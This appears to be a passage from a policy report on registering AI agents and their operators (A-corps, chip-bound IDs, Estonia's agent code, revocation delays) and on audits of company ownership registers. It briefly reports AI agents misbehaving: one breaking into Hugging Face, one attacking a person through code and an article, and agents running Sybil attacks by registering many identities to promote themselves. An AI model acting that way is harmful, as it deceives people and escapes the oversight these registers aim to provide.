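Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A national registry would record its owners and its public keys, which are codes that let anyone check whether a digital signature is genuine.

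The owner gives a secret certificate to a managing AI, which gives narrower permissions to other systems. For example, one can read email but not spend money, and another can make purchases of up to $100. When one of them places an order, the seller checks its signature against the registry, which should take a fraction of a second. The registry can also store the spending limit, so an order for $150 would fail like a card payment over the limit. Anyone harmed can sue the A-corp, and investigators can look up its owners.

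People could presumably own several A-corps, just as they can own several ordinary companies. They are restrained by the requirement that each A-corp have identifiable human owners, and by the possibility that sellers will avoid one with too little money to pay damages. The ownership requirement depends on owners being truthful, which is the usual weak point of company registers.

An agent without a certificate can't make a contract on an A-corp's behalf, so agents that do business have a reason to get one. But MJ Rathbun submitted code and published an article, neither of which needs a contract. Its operator would not have benefited from an A-corp, which would only have given Shambaugh a way to sue.

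Governments have started to consider similar entities. Hadfield and colleagues report that a bill before Argentina's Congress would create companies that people own and agents operate, and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. They also warn that an owner might use such a company to shift liability onto an agent.

Under Werbach's tiered registration, a personal shopping assistant might need a one-line entry or none, while an agent that trades shares might need a full file. Company law similarly requires much more of a listed corporation than of a corner shop. Tiers would keep the register at a manageable size, but somebody would have to decide which tier each agent belongs in. If operators decided for themselves, they might put the riskiest agents in the same tier as shopping assistants.

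### Tying an identity to a chip

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a technical proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's submission and has no formal standing, although Drake's own service, 1id.com, has begun to implement it.

Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. To register, an agent looks for such a chip on the machine it runs on and sends the key's certificate to a registrar, a firm that handles applications. The registrar checks the certificate against a list of trusted manufacturers. It then asks the central registry whether the chip already backs another identity, and sends a challenge that only that chip can answer. If the chip answers correctly, the registry creates a permanent identifier.

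Each chip or security token can back only one identity and can't be reused after that identity is retired, so a thousand identities would require a thousand devices. At $30 each, they would cost $30,000, enough to deter someone who spams web forums but perhaps not a gang that steals millions. One drawback is that the buyer of a second-hand laptop couldn't use its chip to register a new agent if a previous owner had already used it.

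These limits apply only to the top two of five tiers. Agents can also register with a virtual chip from a cloud company or with an ordinary software key, and anyone can make more software keys for free. Since so much software runs on rented cloud machines, a large share of agents would probably end up in the lower tiers. Each business would decide which tiers to accept and how to treat agents with no ID.

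The bigger drawback for a regulator is that the registry does not record who is responsible for an agent. In the May 2026 version, Drake allowed an optional email address for the operator and compared the registry to a birth certificate office, "not a police department". The October version bars operators' contact details from the registry's record and leaves them to registrars and other services. An investigator could learn that the same agent was involved in two frauds without learning whose agent it was. The scheme would be useful for building reputations, but by itself it would perform poorly on linkage.

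### What counts as one agent

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as configured with instructions and tools, the particular process running on a computer, and the authority a person has delegated to it. One model can support thousands of configured agents, and one configured agent can run as thousands of processes. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that a running copy is unique without tying it to hardware.

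The proposals attach their IDs at different points, so they count differently when an agent changes.

| Event | Chan and colleagues | Hadfield and colleagues | Arbel and colleagues | Drake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent | New ID, linked to the original | Registry should track the family tree | Same A-corp, if the copy has its permission | No new identity without another device, in the top two tiers |
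| Two agents merge | New ID, linked to both | Registry should track the merger | No change if both work for one A-corp | Both identities stay on record |
| The operator switches model | New system code | Profile should list the new model | No change | No change |
| The agent starts short-lived helpers | An ID for each, linked to the parent | IDs should work for agents that last 20 milliseconds | Limited permissions from the A-corp | They share an identity or register software keys |

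In the earlier story of the householder with slow internet, the assistant and its seventeen copies would have eighteen IDs under Chan and colleagues' scheme and one under Arbel and colleagues'. Under Drake's system, the householder would have one identity if the assistant and its copies all relied on the chip in a single computer, and eighteen if each made its own software key.

The choice has a large effect on the size of a register. If Dogwood started 5,000 agents a day and each used ten helpers, it would need 55,000 IDs a day under the scheme from 2024, or about 20 million a year. A company can store that many in its own logs, but a public register that listed each one would consist mostly of agents that no longer exist. With an A-corp, Dogwood could have a single entry. A regulator who wants a stable list should therefore register principals or companies and leave individual agents to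 the companies' logs.

Counting agents matters more where their number affects the outcome, as in votes or customer reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Sybil attack, in which an agent registers many identities and uses them to recommend itself. The suggested defence is to allow each person at most one root credential, derive all of that person's agents' credentials from it, and let other agents see when several identities have the same principal. This conflicts with the workshop's pairwise identifiers, which are partly meant to stop businesses from linking identities in this way. A registry might get around the conflict by telling a business whether two customers share a principal without identifying the principal.

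According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), cryptography can stop an attacker from impersonating a registered agent, but it can't stop someone from registering a thousand genuine ones, and only the cost of registering limits that. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that no current standard guarantees that agents that look independent really are. Checks that each user is a different person, such as an eye scan, don't carry over to software, which can be copied almost for free. One alternative it mentions is a deposit for each agent, which, rather like Drake's chips, would make every identity cost something.

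### Revoking an ID

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares an agent ID to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator stop a program that is causing trouble. It also warns that IDs could be stolen, so owners need a way to cancel them. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the company that issued the ID can shut the agent down, and A-corp permissions can be set to expire. Drake gives nobody the power to revoke an identity, so a business that objects to an agent can only refuse to deal with it.

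Agents work so fast that a revocation may arrive too late. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a delay for agents that spend money from a digital wallet. An action requested at time t₀ waits for a period Δ. Just before it goes ahead, the wallet's software checks that the agent's permission has not expired and that nobody has revoked it. If a revocation takes at most λ to reach the register, one sent at time t_r will stop the action as long as

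t_r + λ < t₀ + Δ.

If the delay is one minute and the lag is up to 15 seconds, the owner has 45 seconds after the request to cancel it. A one-minute delay is reasonable for a $50,000 transfer but would be intolerable for every web search.

Cancelling an agent's ID doesn't delete the software, so its operator could start the same model under a new ID within hours. Techdirt's *How To Bell The AI Cat?* argues that enforcing rules requires some long-lived entity that will suffer the consequences and perhaps change its behaviour. It adds that most platforms settle for blocking most attackers, and that the only penalty is a ban or a blocked transaction. Cancelling an ID is therefore a real penalty only if a new one is expensive or the cancelled one can be traced to a person.

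### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone further than other governments. In June 2026 its prime minister announced that agents would receive official digital identities (Euronews, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents*, 2026). Estonians already have state-backed digital identities and can authorise others to act for them online, and the plan would extend that system to agents. Some of the coverage suggested that software would gain legal rights, which Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, calls a misunderstanding.

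Under the draft law, a person could register an agent code, and a shared register would link the code to that person. Authorities could then check whom an agent was acting for. The government first wanted to let individuals and companies register several agents each. According to Daily Baltic, it has since limited the first stage to one agent per individual and will see how that works before going further.

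The narrower plan would be easy to administer because the register would never hold more entries than Estonia has people, and each entry would lead to someone whose identity the state has already verified. But it would miss the agents most likely to concern a regulator. Dogwood, for example, couldn't register even if it were Estonian. Registration would also be voluntary, so a person could leave an agent off, and a single code doesn't limit the number of copies that run under it.

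Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the government 11 pages of criticism in October, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and saying that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, explained that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with the national ID card. He warned that giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection could weaken the security of the whole system. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

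Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear that software was becoming a legal person, but not Ansper's worry about what happens when someone steals or misuses an agent's access. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that the bill's stated aims include guaranteeing that agents' actions are safe and under control, which a register cannot do.

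The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act, as Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, notes.

### Work on common standards

Elsewhere, governments have mostly worked on standards, which let agents and businesses exchange IDs in the same format but don't require anyone to register. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the concept paper identifies five areas to work on but gives no guidance on how to build anything. China issued a national standard on connections between agents in 2026, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, is also working on the subject.

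Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The best developed ones prove that a trusted process is running on a particular machine, but not what it will do next. Others handle a single step of delegation well, such as a person authorising one agent. None can reliably trace authority through several agents in a row, which an investigator would need to do to get from Dogwood's helpers to one of its clients. Many organisations are a long way from needing such a standard, since only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own, according to figures the paper cites. Most of the rest run agents on shared access keys or employees' credentials, so even the organisation's own records may not show which agent did what.

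### Would dishonest agents carry IDs?

The obvious objection to all these plans is that, as with any register, dishonest operators will stay off it.

Arbel and colleagues agree that a voluntary scheme would fail. Some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, have no chance to ask for its ID beforehand. Some agents will lie about their credentials. Sellers of illegal goods prefer customers they can't identify, and many respectable businesses would also rather not check, because checking costs money and a seller that never asked can say it didn't know.

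The proposed schemes would require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and would require businesses to check that they are. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would be shut out of the regulated financial system. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. If enough businesses refused to serve agents without IDs, operators would have to register to get anything done, and dishonest operators would no longer gain an advantage by staying out.

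The penalty would have to be large. Suppose a shop makes $5 on an order from an unregistered agent, and one such order in 10,000 leads to a claim. Refusing these orders would cost the shop $50,000 in profit for each claim it avoids. Unless its share of the claim is more than $50,000, the shop makes more money by not asking whether agents are registered.

How much a business gains by refusing agents without IDs also depends on how many harmless agents have them. If one agent in 1,000 is malicious, and 95% of harmless agents but only 10% of malicious ones have an ID, then about 1.8% of agents without an ID are malicious, 18 times the rate among all agents. A missing ID is then a useful warning sign, although more than 98% of the agents a business turned away would be harmless. If instead only 5% of harmless agents and no malicious ones have an ID, the rate among those without is 0.105%, barely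 above the overall 0.1%, and a business would learn almost nothing by asking for one. The first businesses to refuse service would therefore lose many good customers for very little protection, so few will want to go first without a legal duty.

Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites now use, as an encouraging precedent. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and website owners adopted it to avoid the warnings. Fraudulent websites adopted it too, because certificates are free and prove only that someone controls a web address. If agent IDs were as easy to get, dishonest agents would carry them as well, and a regulator's main problem would become misleading entries instead of missing ones. An operator could pay someone with no money to register as an agent's principal. Chan and colleagues think the risk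 to a lender's reputation may discourage people from lending IDs, but a person hired for the purpose may have little reputation to lose.

A business can refuse an agent without an ID only if it knows the visitor is an agent, and it may not know when the software works inside a customer's own browser. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the ID rule to visitors who fail a test for being human, but acknowledge that software keeps getting better at passing such tests. The rule could then push businesses to ask everyone to prove they are human. This would be easier in Estonia, where citizens already log in to many services with a strong digital identity. Even there, an owner can make an agent pass as a person by giving it their own login.

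Refusing service also does nothing to stop agents that never ask for it, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face in July. Agents excluded from banks may turn to cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues note has no identity layer and little oversight. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human approves, but people who run open-weight models can train that refusal away.

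Mandatory checks therefore seem worth having at a few kinds of business, such as banks, phone companies and sellers of computing power. These are regulated or easy to find, have something that dishonest operators need, and often check their customers already. A register of the agents they check could be fairly complete for large payments and bulk phone calls. It would be much less complete for agents that post on forums or submit code, because those sites have little to gain from checking and the agents can usually pass for people.

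### Privacy

A register that helps investigators could also reveal a lot about ordinary people. A personal AI assistant might book doctors' appointments, read the news and pay bills for years under one ID. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Companies could use the records to rank customers and unfairly refuse some of them, hackers could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, and an overreaching government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

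The workshop's pairwise identifiers would partly address this, since a clinic and a newspaper would see different numbers. Chan and colleagues would reveal a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps only to government authorities. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card. The merchant learns that the card is valid, but the bank doesn't disclose the customer's name unless a court or other legal authority requires it.

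The comparison is fair for merchants but less reassuring about the bank, because a card issuer knows where its customers shop. Similarly, a registry that answers a query every time a business checks an ID would know which businesses each agent visits. The registry could avoid this by issuing signed certificates that businesses verify without contacting it, but a business would then not learn of a revocation until the certificate expired. If certificates lasted 24 hours, a stolen ID could keep working for up to a day. Certificates that expire sooner reduce this risk but require the agent to contact the registry more often, though the registry would see only that the agent was active, not where it went.

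Some of the burden would fall on people who don't use agents, because they may have to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this friction, and they want clear limits on what data registries collect and who can use it. Innocent users could also face accusations if someone else's agent used their ID. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should probably never be the only evidence against anyone. An inventory of agents would need the same caution, because it would show who registered an agent but not necessarily who was using it.

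## Audits of company ownership registers

Britain's register of "people with significant control" opened in 2016, and anyone can download it, so outsiders have been able to audit it closely. Each company must name every individual who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or controls it in some other way. For more than nine years Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, published what companies filed without checking that the people existed. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. People still relied on the register, and searched it 16 billion times in 2025.

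An auditor can compare a register's entries with one another to find those that look odd. Comparing the register with a separate list, if someone has kept one, also shows which entries are missing. Together, these audits have found missing filings (a failure of coverage), false filings (correctness), outdated filings (currency), and true filings that stop at a company or trust without identifying a person (linkage).

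### Missing filings

*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) analysed the register as of 7 June 2024. After duplicates were merged and dissolved companies dropped, 6.1 million companies and other legal entities remained. Of these, 1.2 million (20%) named no individual owner, and most of that group had no ownership record at all. The data doesn't distinguish companies that broke the law from those that had no one to name. A company has no one to name if nobody holds more than 25% of it or controls it in another way, and Britain, unlike many countries, doesn't make such companies name a senior manager instead.

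Britain's other ownership register allows a better test. Since 2022, foreign companies that own land in the UK have had to register with Companies House and name their beneficial owners. HM Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales, separately publishes a list of properties with foreign owners. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) matched the two lists as they stood in August 2023, six months after the registration deadline.

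The list of foreign landowners and the Companies House register shared no reference numbers, so the researchers had to match company names. They found no match for 5,500 landowners. Some of these did not have to register, because they had bought their land before 1999 or had already sold it. Others were on both lists under different spellings. The researchers searched by hand for a random 100 of the unmatched owners and found 13 on the register. After generous allowances for these cases, at least 3,400 companies, or 12% of the foreign companies owning land in England and Wales, had failed to register when they should have. The upper estimate was 17%.

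This is a poor result for a register with so many advantages. Land can't move, the state already had the names of nearly all the companies that should have filed, and it could block unregistered companies from selling their land. A regulator trying to list AI operators would start with none of these advantages.

*Who secretly owns Britain?* (Tax Policy Associates, 2026) repeated the comparison in January 2026 and found that about 8% of owners had still not registered. The rate was 9% for purchases before 2023 but only 1% for those in 2025, probably because buyers' lawyers now raise the matter and lenders insist on registration. Over the same period, however, the share of owners claiming to have no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%. Some of these claims must be true, but it is hard to see why honest ones would double in three years. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has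 emboldened people to make false statements. The total share of owners that did not name a real owner, for whatever reason, was 45% for purchases before 2023, 31% for 2024 and 36% for 2025.

Luxembourg opened its ownership register to the public in 2019. In a project called OpenLux, news organisations led by *Le Monde* then examined more than 3 million official documents on more than 260,000 companies. International Tax Review's *OpenLux shows failures of beneficial ownership registers* reports that more than half of the companies declared no beneficial owner. According to two campaign groups that worked on the data, 80% of investment funds declared none, and 15% gave conflicting information to different tax authorities. A fund with thousands of small investors may have nobody to declare, so some of the 80% were probably within the law. The campaigners objected partly to the definition of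 an owner, which let funds decide whom to leave out. This matters for AI because investment funds own large parts of many start-ups.

The United States has mostly stopped collecting information on who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file when reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. The Act had never covered businesses with more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in sales, so Alder, the frontier developer in the running example, would never have had to file. Dogwood, the start-up that runs agents for small shops, might have had to, and so might the holding companies that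 invest in firms like Alder.

### False filings

Registrars usually check one record at a time. They look for empty fields, ask somebody to swear that the filing is true, or wait for a bank to report that its own records differ. Jofre and Knobel point out that a falsehood repeated consistently across many companies can pass all of these checks, because each filing looks normal on its own. They searched the whole register and found one person listed as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities, whom earlier investigations had linked to an agent that sells ready-made companies. The next four people had 1,064, 810, 665 and 654 entities.

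Jofre and Knobel also found a company with 41 owners who had each declared between 25% and 50% of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025%. Its name suggests that residents set it up to manage their block of flats, so this was probably an honest misunderstanding. They treat such cases as leads for investigators, not as evidence of wrongdoing. Both checks are simple arithmetic, and a registrar of AI agents could run similar ones, but only if each principal had a single identifier across all their entries.

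In 2023, Parliament gave Companies House the power to check filings. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) lists the agency's new legal objectives, including that the register should be accurate and contain "everything it ought to contain". Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors must pass one before they take office, and new owners must pass one within 14 days of notification. Existing directors and owners had a year to comply. A person shows a passport or other document through a government app, or goes through an accountant or solicitor, and receives a personal code to attach to each role they hold.

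Many directors and owners were slow to verify their identities. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters to businesses whose directors or owners had not complied, at a time when the register held 5.5 million companies. In May, 183,000 controlling owners were in default. Official figures cited in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) show that only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had confirmed their identities by the end of June, although many of the rest had not yet reached their deadlines. Some of the delay was clerical. According to *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, a director who also owns the company must submit their verification code once for each role, and people easily overlook the second submission.

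Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026, almost a year after the checks began, 88.1% of companies had complied and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. About 650,000 of the 5.5 million companies on the register had not complied. The final deadline passed on 17 November. In *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), Companies House put compliance at around 90% on 18 November and promised that all remaining companies would be complying or facing action by the end of March 2027. These percentages count companies, so they don't show whether controlling owners, who were well behind directors in June, have caught up.

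The checks have improved the register. They led people to correct more than 75,000 personal details, and Companies House found 14,000 wrong addresses for controlling owners. According to the government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, Companies House had also removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024 under its other new powers, to protect people whose addresses others had used without permission.

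But an identity check shows only that a person is who they claim to be, not that they own the company. On the overseas register, a regulated professional must verify each filing. Advani and colleagues cite a review which concluded that these professionals were good at checking identities but not at checking whether the person was really the owner. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) gives the example of an oligarch who puts shares in the name of his personal chef, who has a passport and would pass an identity check.

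The identity checks also leave out several groups. In June 2026 the government had set no date for including limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, companies that are members of limited liability partnerships, or the officers of companies registered as controlling owners. People who submit filings on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity before November 2027, according to ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026). Anyone who wanted to keep their name out of the checks could use one of these arrangements. Cedar, the reseller in the example, could appoint another company as a director alongside one person who does verify their identity.

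Penalties have been small. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the Insolvency Service's first identity-check cases and fined them £80, £166 and £307, before costs (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). Britain does prosecute directors for missing paperwork, and courts convicted 360 of them of filing offences in the first quarter of 2026 (Young, *360 directors convicted of filing offences in three months, Companies House says*, 2026). Prosecutions under the ownership rules are much rarer, and fell from 43 in 2016 to none in 2022. A false owner is harder to prove than a missing document because the prosecutor has to find out who the real owner is.

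### Stale filings

None of the audits directly measured how many entries had gone out of date, and an auditor who finds a wrong name usually can't tell whether it was wrong from the start. The rules do let entries go out of date, since a foreign company on the overseas register has to update its entry only once a year. A new owner could stay off the register for almost twelve months, and Advani and colleagues note that the company might sell the land in the meantime. If owners changed every five years on average, the formula in the first section gives about 91% of entries correct on a given day with yearly updates, compared with 82% with New York's two-year renewals.

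An auditor's comparison list may also be out of date. Companies House told Advani and colleagues that about 800 foreign companies had sold all their land since February 2022, but the Land Registry may still have listed some of them as owners. If the researchers had treated that list as current, they would have accused those companies of failing to register.

Old entries also distort counts. When Jofre and Knobel removed dissolved and inactive entities from the British register, the number of entities fell by 32%, so counting every row would have overstated the number of active companies by nearly half. Keeping historical records is still good practice, because investigators need to know who owned a company in the past. A register of AI models would have the same counting problem within a year or two, since developers replace models much faster than companies dissolve.

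### True filings that stop at a company or a trust

A British company can generally name another company as its controlling owner only if that company is on the British register or a stock exchange. Otherwise it must name an individual. In early 2025, Tax Policy Associates searched the register for foreign companies named as controlling owners, excluded those it could identify as listed on a stock exchange, and found about 50,000 cases, down from 65,000 in its first attempt. Some of these were innocent mistakes. A few companies had mistyped their own addresses (for example, "Enlgand"), and others had so many shareholders that they should have declared no controlling owner.

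Most of the 50,000 entries may be true, since a company in Panama or Jersey does hold the shares, but a reader who looks up that company learns nothing more. A company secretary who replied to the article wrote that many overseas parent companies and their advisers don't know the rule, and that the registrar's system accepted the entries. A form that refused foreign companies without a stock-exchange listing would prevent many of these entries at unusually low cost.

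Gaps involving trusts are harder to fix because the filing is often lawful. Under a trust, one party (the trustee, often a professional firm) manages property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). Advani and colleagues found that at least 27% of the foreign companies on the overseas register, relating to 69,000 properties, were part of a trust structure. If the registered owner is a trustee, Companies House usually has the beneficiary's name but withholds it from the public. If the landowning company is itself the trustee, the law at the time didn't require it to mention the trust. The register then displayed the trustee's shareholders, who usually had no claim on the property. Such an entry is worse than a blank, because a reader who sees a name has no reason to keep looking. Advani and colleagues estimated that this affected 18,000 properties, and that no part of government held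 the missing information for 17,000 of them.

One audit of the UK's register of overseas entities found that essential information about the owners was missing or not public for 71% of the 152,000 properties that foreign companies held in England and Wales. A property passed only if the public could identify at least one real beneficiary and rule out any others. Most failures resulted from how Parliament wrote the law, and only 6% to 9% of properties appeared to belong to companies that had illegally failed to register. The government objected that the register was meant to identify the owners of the companies, not of the land, and that trust information should stay within government. Even by that standard, information was missing for 31% of properties. The 31% figure is the better guide to what an AI regulator could expect from confidential filings, and the 71% figure is the better guide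 to how little journalists and rivals could check.

The study could not test whether the registered owners were the real ones, so fewer than 29% of properties may have had accurate information. The later analysis by Tax Policy Associates found that 44% of cases hid the owner, including 21% where the only name belonged to a trustee. That is lower than the 64% of land titles that failed in the earlier study, but disclosure may not have improved much, because the think tank used a looser test. It counted about 98,000 cases, close to the earlier study's 94,000 land titles.

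A register that refers readers to another register also inherits that register's faults. When a foreign company's owner was another foreign company on the same register, Advani and colleagues could not get valid information about the parent's owners in 77% of cases. A chain of AI records from Alder to Birch, the cloud company, and on to Cedar would be similarly vulnerable, because one bad entry would make the good ones after it useless.

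### A 12% stake under New York's rule

New York's section 1428 sets a 5% threshold for privately held developers, which is much stricter than Britain's 25%. Advani and colleagues recommended the same 5% level for the overseas register. They point out that with a 25% threshold, five sanctioned oligarchs could each own a fifth of a company without any of them having to register. With a 5% threshold, it would take more than 20 people to own a company without anyone having to register. This assumes that each shareholder is a different person.

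Suppose Rowan, an investor, owns 12% of Alder through three holding companies with 4% each, and no document states that the three have the same owner. Alder would have to list him if he held the shares directly, but its statement leaves him out because each block is under 5%. The holding companies are cheap to set up. If they are American, the federal government no longer asks who owns them, so New York could not look up their owner in federal records.

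Whether Alder has broken the law depends on whether New York adds together one person's indirect stakes. Jofre and Knobel argue that any ownership threshold implicitly requires a company to look behind every shareholder, because otherwise it cannot know whether anyone's combined holdings exceed the threshold. Alder would find Rowan if it did this, but would omit him in good faith if it only copied its list of shareholders.

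The same 12% could go wrong in each of the ways that the audits found:

| Failure | What happens | What New York's office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Alder knows that Rowan is behind all three blocks and leaves him out | No entry for the 12% |
| False | Alder lists Rowan's accountant as the owner of the 12% | A real person who would pass an identity check |
| Stale | Three strangers own the holding companies when Alder files, and Rowan buys them a year later | No entry for the 12%, which was correct when Alder filed |
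| Stops at a company or a trust | Rowan puts all 12% in one Jersey company that a trust owns, and Alder lists the company | A true entry with nobody's name on it |

Outdated entries are the hardest to prevent. Alder has to report material changes, but Rowan bought the holding companies that own Alder rather than Alder's shares, so Alder's own records look the same as before.

A regulator could ask Alder to state the size of every holding it lists, as Advani and colleagues recommended for Britain's overseas register. If Alder listed 88% of its shares, an official would see that 12% was unaccounted for. But a gap like that would be normal, since employees of AI companies often own small stakes, so officials would need to see the small holdings too. The Tax Justice Network, the campaign group where Knobel works, wants companies to disclose everyone who owns even one share. Alder would then have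 to list the three blocks and, if there were also a duty to look through holding companies, Rowan. Without that duty, the office would have three company names and no reason to connect them.

If Alder went public, New York's threshold would rise to 50%, so Rowan could openly hold his 12% without appearing in the statement. The office could still find him, because American securities rules require anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company to disclose the stake.

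A regulator that missed Rowan could still find out that Alder is responsible for its own model. Missing Rowan would matter if the regulator wanted to know whether a foreign government had bought into a laboratory, or whether two apparently competing developers had the same backer.

### Large developers and small operators

The kind of failure seems to depend on the kind of owner. In the 2026 data from Tax Policy Associates, only about 3% of the cases involving Guernsey companies were unregistered, but 46% named only trustees. The unregistered share was about two-thirds for Singaporean companies and 93% for Saudi ones. Guernsey has a large industry of professional trustees who know the British rules, while many of the Singaporean and Saudi owners may never have heard of the register. The data can't confirm this explanation, but it is consistent with the fact that failures to register almost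 disappeared once lawyers and lenders were involved in each purchase.

Frontier developers are likely to behave more like the Guernsey companies, because they have lawyers and are too prominent to skip filing unnoticed. They are also unlikely to lie, because investors, auditors and former employees know who owns the shares and could expose a false statement. Outdated entries are more likely, since fast-growing AI companies can bring in new investors several times between renewals, though the press usually reports the large deals. The most common failure will probably be a true entry that names an investment fund, holding company or trustee but not the people behind it. An official with a list of a dozen developers could phone each one and ask who those people are.

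Nobody could do that for thousands of firms like Dogwood and Cedar. Missing filings would probably be the largest problem, followed by honest mistakes and entries that became outdated when a firm changed its suppliers or address. There might be few false filings, but they would be hard to distinguish from the many innocent errors. Some of the 1.2 million British entities listed with no individual owner are hiding one, and even after all the audits nobody knows how many.

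Britain raised compliance from roughly half of directors to around 90% of companies in under five months by repeatedly writing to people and threatening them with prosecution. A regulator of AI operators would not have a comparable list of people to write to.

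## Experiments and comparisons on what makes declarations truthful

An audit can show that at least 12% of foreign landowners stayed off Britain's register, but not what would have made them file. Finding that out requires comparing cases that differ in their rules, or in the pressure to follow them, but in little else. Nobody seems to have done this for AI registers, but several studies have done it for companies, banks, property and tax.

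### Shopping for an anonymous company

Incorporation services set up companies for a fee. International standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that writes the rules against money laundering, require these services to establish who will really own each company. In 2011 and 2012, researchers posed as customers to see whether the services complied, sending 2,280 emails to 1,639 services in 176 countries (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017, *Anonymous shell companies*). Each email came from an invented consultant in a wealthy, low-corruption country such as Norway or New Zealand, who wanted a confidential company and asked which identity documents the service needed.

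The researchers assigned the wording at random. About half of the emails made only the basic request. The rest added that FATF's rules call for identity documents, and some of these also mentioned legal penalties or said that reputable businessmen want to do the right thing. Random assignment makes the groups of services alike on average, so any difference in their replies beyond what chance would explain can be attributed to the wording.

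Services ignored 47% of the emails, refused 10%, and answered the other 980 with an offer. Of these offers, 399 required a certified copy of a photo ID, as the standards do, 378 required only an uncertified copy, and 203 required no photo ID. Each email therefore had about a 9% chance of getting an offer of an anonymous company, and a customer who wrote to 30 services would have had a 94% chance of at least one such offer. Similarly, an AI operator who wants to avoid checks needs to find only one cloud company or reseller that doesn't make them.

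Across the whole sample, none of the added sentences significantly raised the share of services that asked for certified ID. In tax havens, the warning about penalties cut that share from 40% to 24%, while the share that didn't reply rose from 35% to 45%. Allred and colleagues presume that services which would otherwise have asked for ID ignored the email instead. This is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because the warning came from the customer and so could tell a service something about that customer but nothing about its own chance of a fine.

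Incorporation firms didn't scrutinize riskier customers more closely. In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), Findley, Nielson and Sharman randomly varied the customer's apparent riskiness and the money on offer in emails to 1,793 firms. Their summary, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), reports that signs of corruption reduced both replies and compliance, and that offering to pay a premium also reduced compliance. Part of the corruption result may arise because a careful firm that ignores a suspicious email no longer counts as one that asked for ID.

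Location mattered much more than wording. Services in tax havens asked for certified ID in response to 37% of emails, compared with 13% in the mostly rich OECD countries and 10% in developing countries. The researchers had predicted that havens would do best, because they depend on the incorporation business and are too weak to ignore being put on FATF's blacklist.

FATF also rates each country's laws, but these ratings barely predicted what firms did. Even the most informative one explained less than 4% of the variation. A government could therefore pass a sensible law on customer checks at cloud companies and have little idea whether anyone followed it. It could find out by repeating the experiment with its own test customers. If 20% of companies failed the check, 400 test applications would measure that share to within about four percentage points.

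### Banks that treat every customer alike

Banks are larger than incorporation services and regulators watch them more closely, so they might do better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, approached about 5,000 banks on behalf of real companies they had set up in places including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands and Bangladesh. They also formed a trust in Pakistan, where their application to form a company was still pending after two years. They randomly assigned which company wrote to each bank, whether the email mentioned penalties or demanded secrecy, and whether it said the firm's business was worth more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

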